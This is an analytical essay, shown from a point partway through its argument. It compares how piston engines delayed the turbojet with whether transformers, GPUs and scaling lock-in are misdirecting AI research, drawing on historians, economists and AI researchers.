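Still, propellers lose efficiency gradually as their tips speed up. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber, which first flew in 1952, reaches about 575 miles per hour with propellers whose tips move faster than sound. But gas turbines of about 12,000 horsepower or more drive those propellers, and no piston engine in service came close to that power. Piston engines and propellers therefore had separate limits, and the jet engine avoided both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change notes in *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* that early military jets escaped the propeller's aerodynamic limit, although they used fuel inefficiently.

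### Constant's presumptive anomaly

Engineers often look for a new technology after the old one has failed at something, but in 1930 piston engines were still improving quickly, and no aircraft yet flew at 200 metres per second. Constant (1980), in *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, coined the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where engineers have scientific reasons to expect that a technology which works well now will fail under future conditions, or that a very different one would do much better. The propeller calculation is an example, since anyone could have done it years before an aircraft flew fast enough to confirm it.

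At a congress in Rome in 1935, leading aerodynamicists seriously discussed flight at and beyond the speed of sound, and one of them proposed the swept-back wing. Engine manufacturers paid no attention to this public warning. NASA quotes the German jet pioneer Hans von Ohain as saying later that it "should have scared the hell out of them."

Historians disagree about whether this reasoning produced the jet engine. *Exploring Unknown Technology* credits the jet largely to aerodynamicists. NASA disputes Constant's account and finds little evidence that concerns about propeller tips influenced either von Ohain or his British rival, Frank Whittle. It argues that both men wanted a simpler engine, designed for flight from the start rather than adapted from the car.

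Whittle's own statements suggest a view between Constant's and NASA's. As a cadet in 1928, he predicted that aircraft would fly at 500 miles per hour in the stratosphere. In 1935 he told a banker that piston engines were "exhausted" because they could not become more powerful without becoming too complicated. He therefore expected the existing technology to fail under future conditions, though apparently because of thin air and complexity more than propeller tips. Constant's concept also covers the expectation that a new technology will simply be much better. NASA's objection therefore weakens Constant's explanation of what the inventors were thinking, but the case still fits his definition.

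Engineers can recognise a presumptive anomaly only if they have a theory good enough to predict failure. Aerodynamicists had such a theory for propellers, but Brooks offers nothing comparable for deep learning. He says that nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence will be to reach.

### Whittle and von Ohain

In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes incoming air into a combustion chamber, where fuel burns continuously. The hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor, then rushes out through a nozzle and pushes the aircraft forward. Maxime Guillaume had patented such an engine in France in 1921, but nobody had built one that worked.

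Whittle had the idea in 1929, while training as a flying instructor in the Royal Air Force, and applied for a patent in January 1930, aged 22. He lacked the engineering knowledge to build the engine, so he studied engineering, first on an air force course and then at Cambridge. In 1935 a former fellow officer found him an investment bank willing to invest £2,000, and his company, Power Jets, was formed in March 1936. Its first engine ran in April 1937 but raced out of control because fuel from earlier tests had collected in the combustion chamber. A turbine broke up in 1938, and Whittle had to rebuild the engine from salvaged parts because he couldn't afford new ones. An aircraft with one of his engines flew on 15 May 1941.

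Von Ohain began thinking about turbojets in 1933, as a physics student at Göttingen. He paid for a first model, built by his car mechanic, Max Hahn, but it couldn't run without help from another motor. In 1936 his professor introduced him to the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel, who hired both men. Von Ohain put off the difficult problem of burning petrol by first building a hydrogen engine, which ran in March 1937, according to Invention & Technology. A petrol-burning version took two more years. On 27 August 1939 it powered the Heinkel He 178 on a six-minute flight, the first by a turbojet aircraft.

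NASA says that von Ohain learned of Whittle's patent only after completing his own design. IMechE, a British professional body for mechanical engineers, has published an article questioning whether the German work was independent. According to the article, Whittle's patent became public in April 1931 and reached Berlin that August, where companies and research institutes received the details. Whichever account is right, European engineers could have read about the turbojet eight years before one flew.

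Early jet engines were already powerful for their weight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) reports that the Welland, a production version of Whittle's engine, weighed 850 pounds (386 kilograms) and produced 1,600 pounds of thrust. Power is thrust multiplied by speed, so at 410 miles per hour the Welland produced about 1,750 horsepower, or 4.5 horsepower per kilogram. That is roughly twice the figure for the Merlin 66, and the Welland needed no propeller. The Welland's true figure is somewhat lower, because thrust drops a little as speed rises. At 100 miles per hour, the same thrust would give only about 430 horsepower.

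### How experts judged the gas turbine

Most engine experts thought the gas turbine had no future in aircraft. The most influential American assessment was *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, Buckingham's 1923 report for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor. He calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and would be heavier and more complicated.

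His main reason was sound. Suppose that an engine takes in air at the aircraft's speed, v, and expels it at a higher speed, u, measured relative to the aircraft. Leaving aside the small mass of fuel, each kilogram of air provides thrust in proportion to u − v, and so does useful work of v(u − v). The engine has to add (u² − v²)/2 of energy to the air, so the efficiency of propulsion is

2v/(u + v)

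A propeller speeds up a lot of air by a small amount. At a flight speed of v = 100 metres per second, the air might leave it at u = 120, making it 91% efficient. A jet with u = 500 would be only 33% efficient at that speed, but 67% efficient at 250 metres per second. Buckingham knew that jets compared better with propellers as speed increased, and his conclusion applied only to "such flying speeds as are now in prospect".

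He was wrong to rule out light machinery. His design had no turbine, although *Exploring Unknown Technology* states that he assumed the turbine would be as heavy as those in factories. He assumed that a piston engine would drive the compressor, because he thought the pressures a turbine-driven compressor could achieve at the time were too low to be worth considering. His calculations called for compressing the air at least sevenfold, whereas Whittle designed his first engine to compress it about fourfold. Whittle's engine used a lot of fuel but was light enough to fly.

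NACA's staff kept using the report after its assumptions about speed were outdated. When a naval officer proposed a gas-turbine jet in the late 1920s, two engine specialists at the Langley laboratory rejected the idea. The aerodynamicist Eastman Jacobs recommended "some simple tests" in March 1928, but the head of the laboratory sided with the specialists, as *Exploring Unknown Technology* describes. Jacobs did not get permission until January 1939 to redo Buckingham's calculation, this time for speeds of about 500 miles per hour.

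Others reached similar verdicts:

- Sanford Moss of General Electric, America's leading gas-turbine researcher before the First World War, gave up when his best design used four times as much fuel per horsepower as a piston engine.
- Roy Fedden, an engineer at the British engine maker Bristol, predicted in 1933 that any radically different engine would probably appear in cars before aircraft.
- Engineers at the American engine maker Pratt & Whitney and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reviewed a proposal by Vladimir Pavlecka of Douglas Aircraft in the mid-1930s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they agreed that it wouldn't work and that there would be nothing useful for it to do if it did.
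- Britain's Air Ministry decided in 1936 that Whittle's engine would never have military value, though it let him work on it for six hours a week.

But experts had also seen many promising ideas fail. In the 1930s most of them expected the next advance to be the diesel engine. NACA's engine researchers concentrated on it for years, but diesels proved too heavy. Henry Arnold, the American air force chief who brought Whittle's engine to the United States, wrote in October 1941 that in thirty years he had seen too many inventions that were supposed to revolutionise aviation, and that he was "enthusiastic" but "not super-enthusiastic". Korzekwa surveyed technological advances and found that experts usually disagree about what will work until it succeeds. Experts' doubts about the turbojet are therefore not enough to show that piston engines had distorted their judgement.

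### What piston engines contributed to the jet

Much of the turbojet came from piston-engine research. A supercharger is a compressor, and Whittle and von Ohain both chose the centrifugal type, which flings air outwards from a spinning disc, because it was simple to build and already common on piston engines. A turbocharger, a supercharger driven by a turbine in the engine's exhaust, is even more like a turbojet. After abandoning gas turbines, Moss spent two decades developing turbochargers at General Electric with army funding. Turbines repeatedly exploded during this work, and the company developed alloys that could withstand the heat.

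Invention & Technology concludes that General Electric had "two-thirds of a turbojet" and lacked only the combustion chamber. When one of Whittle's engines arrived in October 1941, the company copied the design, and an American jet flew within a year. In July 1943 NACA's head of supercharger research joked that people would soon be asking, "What kind of engine have you got on your supercharger?" The success of turbochargers had encouraged Americans to think they needed nothing else, but it also helped them catch up.

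The alloys were just as important. Germany was short of nickel, chromium and cobalt, so the engine of its main jet fighter, the Messerschmitt Me 262, needed a new combustion chamber every 25 to 50 hours. Fuel research helped less. High-octane petrol let piston engines compress their fuel-air mixture further without premature burning, but turbojets don't need it and mostly burn kerosene. NACA's research on diesels was more useful, because designers of jet combustion chambers later used what it had learned about fuel sprays.

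Committees that excluded piston-engine makers did not always do better. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, the chairman of NACA, set up a committee on jet propulsion and left out the three big engine companies. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Early Gas Turbines* (2012) says the army thought these firms were too busy with war production to take on turbine contracts. NASA doubts that this was why Bush left them off the committee, because the steam-turbine makers on it were just as busy, and suggests that he distrusted the engine companies' interest in keeping things as they were. The steam-turbine makers favoured the axial compressor, which sends air through many rows of blades and resembled their own products. It was the better design in the long run, but it was much harder to build, and vibration broke the blades. Engine companies would probably have chosen the centrifugal type, as Whittle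 had. In Germany, the supercharger expert Anselm Franz designed the Me 262's engine at Junkers, an established engine maker.

Piston engines also remained the better choice for many purposes. The best piston-engined fighters were faster than the first American jet, which reached about 410 miles per hour. Airlines bought piston-engined airliners into the 1950s. Many early gas turbines in civil aircraft drove propellers, which suit moderate speeds. For short flights in a small, slow aeroplane, a piston engine is still usually cheaper.

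### How much the piston engine delayed the jet

By the late 1930s, piston engines and propellers were near a physical limit for fast flight, and aerodynamicists could have explained why. No such limit was near for slow or long-distance flight. An alternative had been known on paper since 1921 and in working form since 1937. Aircraft engines therefore support the misdirection claim better than vacuum tubes do, because vacuum tubes had no working alternative when engineers built the first electronic computers.

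Piston engines influenced how experts judged new engines. Experts looked at fuel consumption at the speeds of the day, which was a sensible test for an airliner but made an engine intended for 500 miles per hour look useless. There is less evidence that piston engines drew money away from jets. Whittle lacked money because officials didn't believe in his engine. He needed only a few thousand pounds at first, which the Air Ministry could have paid without giving up anything else.

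Engineers' time was scarcer, especially during the war. Rolls-Royce took up jet production in 1943, after finishing its most important work on the Merlin. Benjamin Pinkel, a senior NACA engine researcher, recalled that in December 1942 military leaders told his colleagues to stop all jet research and concentrate on five piston engines. The order diverted effort from jets, but it was reasonable, since those piston engines could affect the war and a new jet probably could not. General Electric's copy of Whittle's engine had already flown by then.

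Much of the earlier work carried over to jet engines, including compressors, alloys, knowledge of combustion, trained staff and even test equipment. NACA built a wind tunnel in Cleveland that simulated high altitude, mainly to solve the problems of large piston engines, but the first engine it tested there, in February 1944, was a turbojet. Cylinders, valves and high-octane petrol, however, were of little use to jet designers.

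The delay was therefore probably a few years. Six years passed between Whittle's patent application and the founding of Power Jets, which is a rough upper limit on how long early disbelief delayed the jet in Britain. Whittle spent much of that time learning the engineering he needed, and alloys that let turbine blades last more than 25 hours became available only in 1942. The United States lost more time, since it had skilled turbine engineers but no serious turbojet project of its own before 1940. The case supports a modest version of the misdirection claim, which is that the success of piston engines led experts to judge jets by the wrong test and so delayed a better engine for fast aircraft by a few years.

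## Whether transformers and GPUs are misdirecting research now

By 1937 engineers could compare a working turbojet with the piston engine. Nobody has a comparable rival to the transformer, so people who think that transformers and GPUs are misdirecting research have to argue from a general mechanism that economists call lock-in. A technology gets better and cheaper as more people use it, until an alternative can't compete even if it would have been better after equally wide use.

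### Arthur's payoff table

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that lock-in can happen without anyone making a mistake. In his simplest example, everyone has the same needs and chooses between technologies A and B. Each person's payoff depends on how many people have already adopted the technology they choose.

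| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter can get 10 from A or 4 from B, and sensibly takes A. That makes A slightly better and leaves B at 4, so the next adopter has even more reason to take A, and nobody ever adopts B. If everyone had chosen B, it would have caught up with A after 30 adoptions and given far more after 100. The first hundred adopters would have received about 1,900 in total from B, compared with the roughly 1,500 they receive from A.

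Chance can also decide the winner. In an earlier version, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, supposed that half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and that they arrive in random order. Someone who prefers A gets a + r·n(A) from it and b + r·n(B) from B, where n counts earlier adopters and a is larger than b. She switches to B when

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b)/r

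Suppose A is worth 5 more than B to someone, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. She switches to B once it is more than 50 adopters ahead. If people who prefer B switch to A at the same lead, the lead drifts like the score in a coin-tossing game until it passes 50 in one direction, typically after a few thousand adoptions. From then on, everyone chooses the same technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that such examples leave out foresight and ownership. Someone who owned B and knew the table could pay people to adopt B. The first adopter would need 6 to make up the difference, the eleventh would need 3 and the twenty-first would need nothing. As long as nobody subsidised A, about 60 in total would be enough to start B, and the eventual gain would be about 400.

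Liebowitz and Margolis count lock-in as inefficient only if someone could have known of the better choice and brought it about. Their main case is VHS, which people often cite as an inferior technology that won. Sony's Betamax had the American home video market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of launching there because VHS's larger cassettes recorded for longer. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) conclude that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets lack empirical support, but that less is known about choices outside markets.

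AI research is partly outside markets. Nobody owns a general idea such as sparse networks the way a company owns a video format, so nobody can be sure of recovering the cost of subsidising its early users. Researchers may also not know which choice is better, in which case they could lose a great deal to lock-in even if everyone chose sensibly.

### Chips for matrices, and models for the chips

In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a feedback loop in AI. Chips favour algorithms built on matrix multiplication, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies design more specialised chips for them. Researchers turn as many problems as they can into matrix multiplications to benefit from decades of tuning, but nobody has shown that every part of intelligence fits that form.

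Nvidia's published peak speeds for two of its chips show how this raises the cost of alternatives.

| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | 125 | 989 | 7.9 times |
| Other arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, trillion operations per second | 15.7 | 67 | 4.3 times |
| Data moved to or from main memory, trillion bytes per second | 0.9 | 3.35 | 3.7 times |

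Suppose that in 2017 a method limited by memory bandwidth was as fast as one limited by matrix multiplication. Five years later it would have been about half as fast as the other, although neither method had changed. This is partly because it is physically easier to add arithmetic units to a chip than to move data faster, and partly because Nvidia chose to use much of the added capacity for units that only multiply matrices.

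Chip makers have also adapted to what researchers discovered. Neural networks turned out to work with less precise numbers, so Nvidia added an 8-bit floating-point format to the H100 and a 4-bit one to its next generation of chips. Since 2020 its chips can also skip zeros in a matrix, but only if two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This fits Hooker's observation that chip makers mostly design for an older generation of models with proven commercial uses.

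Researchers reshape ideas to suit the chips. Sparse attention, for example, originally ran badly on GPUs because it had to fetch scattered entries. In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), Yuan, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek had the model choose whole blocks of neighbouring tokens instead, which a GPU can fetch together. On texts of 64,000 tokens, their kernels ran up to nine times as fast as full attention in the forward pass and six times as fast in the backward pass. A model with 27 billion weights that used this method did about as well on most tests as one with full attention. Mixture-of-experts models similarly skip large blocks of the network rather than single connections.

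An idea can therefore join the mainstream if someone finds a version made of large blocks, but methods that don't involve large matrices can't be adapted this way. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest making accelerators more programmable, as Nvidia did when it opened its graphics chips to scientific computing. They consider a chip already too specialised if it can't adapt to new approaches as they appear.

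### Alternatives that suit GPUs badly

The case for misdirection is stronger if the neglected alternatives look promising. Some of them have produced good results on a small scale.

Unstructured sparsity means removing a network's least important individual connections wherever they occur, which leaves zeros scattered through its matrices. In *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment*, Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024) removed up to 70% of the weights of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. After further training, it matched the full model on the tasks they fine-tuned it for. With 30% of the weights left, the greatest possible speed-up is about 3.3 times. The speed-up they reported depended on the hardware, at up to 3 times on CPUs but only 1.7 times on GPUs. On a chip from Cerebras, which can skip scattered zeros, the saving in training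 time was close to the theoretical limit.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more closely. Their units send signals only when something changes, and memory sits next to the circuits that use it. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that avoids matrix multiplication and was adapted to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The paper reports that the model ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. But the results were preliminary, and the model had 370 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

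Analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. A voltage across the device produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply inside its memory, without fetching any weights. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran a speech network with 45 million weights at close to its normal accuracy. Their chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second for each watt. An H100 GPU peaks at about 2.8 trillion per watt with 8-bit numbers, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Electrical noise limits the precision of analogue chips, which makes them harder to use for training than for running a finished network. Analogue chips also multiply matrices, so they are an alternative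 to the GPU but not to the methods that run on it.

Local learning rules are a bigger departure. Backpropagation sends corrections back through the whole network, whereas a local rule adjusts each connection using only nearby information, as the brain seems to do. One such method, predictive coding, takes many small steps to settle into a solution before each adjustment, which is slow on a GPU. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained predictive-coding networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. In 2018, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues found that several biologically inspired rules did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

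The evidence is strongest for techniques that make existing kinds of network run more efficiently, and weakest for a different way of learning. These results don't show whether a leading model built another way would beat a transformer, because nobody has given the alternatives comparable chips, software and money.

### Hooker's doubts about scaling

Lock-in does more harm if the dominant technology is running out of improvements. In 2020 Hooker doubted that researchers could keep making neural networks better by making them bigger, and compared trying to reach human-level intelligence this way to building "a ladder to the moon". Her main example was Inception, a family of image-recognition networks. From version 3 to version 4, the network grew from 21.8 million to 41.1 million weights, but its accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. She also cited GPT-3's estimated training cost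 of $12 million or more.

This is no longer good evidence that scaling was near its end. The best networks now reach about 90% on ImageNet. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 surprised most observers because its size did not bring the diminishing returns they expected. Companies now pay roughly ten times Hooker's figure for the computing in one leading training run. Large models have also kept improving into 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index.

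The Inception figures were not unusual. Errors fell from 21.2% to 20%, or by about a seventeenth, while the number of weights nearly doubled. OpenAI's 2020 scaling research found almost the same rate for language models, whose prediction error fell by about 5% with each doubling of their weights. (The SIGARCH article gives 5% as the gain from doubling compute, but the paper's figure for compute is nearer 3.4%.) The error was roughly proportional to

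C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute. Halving the error would therefore take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. By this measure returns were always small, but small reductions in error brought large gains in what the models could do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* concludes that scaling has clearly worked. Hooker was right that each improvement was small for its cost, but this was a poor sign that improvement would soon stop.

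Her comparison with the brain has held up better. The brain uses little energy and learns from far fewer labelled examples than neural networks do. It can also learn new things without losing old skills, whereas neural networks often forget earlier training when they are trained on new data. These differences show that there are other ways to build intelligence, but they don't show that anyone knows how to do it.

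Hooker has since moved to a different argument. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better, because some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relation between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, repeats two of her examples, in which Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beats Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion.

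But counting weights exaggerates the difference. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, Falcon had about 22 times as many weights but used only about five times as much compute to train. Llama is also newer, so the comparison mainly shows that algorithms and data improved. Bigger models can benefit from the same improvements.

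Her point about uncertainty has better support. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. So a developer may know how well a larger model will predict text without knowing what it will be able to do. This uncertainty is a reason to keep alternatives available, but it also makes it hard to say when the present approach will stall.

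### Alexander's case for waiting

If the approach does stall, the harm from lock-in depends on how quickly researchers can switch. The blogger Scott Alexander expects them to switch quickly. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he answers people who think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, must be far off because it needs a new paradigm.

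He first estimates how soon one might arrive. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance of still waiting after another x years is

t/(t + x)

By this estimate, an advance that has gone unmatched for some number of years has a 75% chance of staying unmatched for another third of that time. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years.

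The rule is useful mainly when nothing else is known, and its estimate depends on which past advances count as paradigms. Alexander's own list includes the reasoning methods of 2024. If those were a new paradigm, the latest paradigm would be only two years old, and the next one would probably arrive much sooner. He expects growing numbers of researchers, and eventually AI systems, to make progress faster than the rule suggests.

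He also writes that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. As long as language models keep improving, laboratories don't need an alternative and won't risk much on one. If improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals and then continue from where they left off. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time went into scaling up, and a successor would have enough compute from the start.

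Alexander's account is consistent with much of the misdirection claim, since laboratories that won't pursue alternatives while language models improve are showing the inertia that Hooker describes. He denies only that this inertia causes a long delay. Whether it does depends on the hardware that the successor to transformers needs. A new kind of network that suits GPUs could probably reach a large scale within months. One that needed a new chip would have to wait two or three years for it, and Hooker cites an estimate of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. The neglected proposals may also be less ready than Alexander assumes, because small experiments can't show which of them will improve with scale.

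### Byrnes and the undiscovered method

Steven Byrnes, whose low estimate of algorithmic progress was mentioned earlier, takes a position between these two. He expects language models never to reach AGI, however much compute and engineering companies add. He thinks a fairly simple and far more powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered, and he cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that one exists. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its instructions must be short enough to fit in the human genome, and it let people invent farming, science and rockets without any change to its design.

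He expects the new method to need very little compute, and guesses that a single gaming GPU could train a system with human abilities from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022.

One objection is that with so much money at stake, someone would already have found such a method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but answers that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, go unnoticed for a long time. The comparison is weak because few people were trying to improve suitcases. His better answer is that neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex and still disagree about how it works, although it plainly does work.

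Critics also doubt that the brain is simple, because it contains many specialised parts besides the cortex, and genes may not directly encode some of its design. Its size is another difficulty, since it has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each were a one-byte weight, they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming GPU. However, nobody has established that a connection is equivalent to a weight.

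Several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba and a modern version of the LSTM, have roughly matched it at similar scale. Some critics infer that scale and data matter more than design, which would leave little room for a much better algorithm. But all these designs learn by backpropagation and mostly predict text. They may share a limit that a different kind of learning would avoid, so their similar results are little evidence for or against Byrnes's proposal.

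If Byrnes is right, most AI researchers are working on the wrong thing, but GPUs are not the reason. A method that can run on one gaming GPU doesn't need special hardware, and researchers haven't found it because they lack the right idea. His view therefore supports the claim that attention and money misdirect research, and contradicts the selection claim. He would also welcome a delay in finding the method, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to make a system built with it safe.

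### The four historical questions, asked today

Nobody yet knows whether transformers and GPUs are near a physical limit. The brain's low energy use shows that much more efficient machines are possible, but not how much further GPUs can improve. Transformers have no equivalent of the propeller calculation. Scaling laws describe a gradual decline in returns and don't predict the level of ability at which progress stops.

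Researchers know of alternatives, including all of those above, but cannot yet say whether any of them is better for building highly capable AI. Most are where the turbojet was between its first patent and its first working engine, and ideas at that stage usually fail. No one has yet written down a design for Byrnes's preferred alternative.

Transformers and GPUs draw effort away from alternatives. Chip designers add units for matrix multiplication, programmers tune kernels for attention, and a new method has to compete on machines built for the old one. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of reasoning, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". His figure is a guess, and the effect on funding is less clear than the effect on researchers' time, because investors might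 not have put as much money into AI without the success of language models. Some of that money now reaches alternatives. Chollet started a company in 2025 to pursue a different approach, and LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to do the same.

We cannot know how much present work will carry over until we know what will succeed transformers on GPUs. If it is another kind of neural network that runs on accelerators, most of the data centres, frameworks, training data and skills will remain useful, as compressors and alloys did for the jet engine. Analogue or neuromorphic hardware would make many of the chips and kernels obsolete but could still use the buildings, the power supply and some of the mathematics. Today's language models might also help researchers find and program whatever replaces them.
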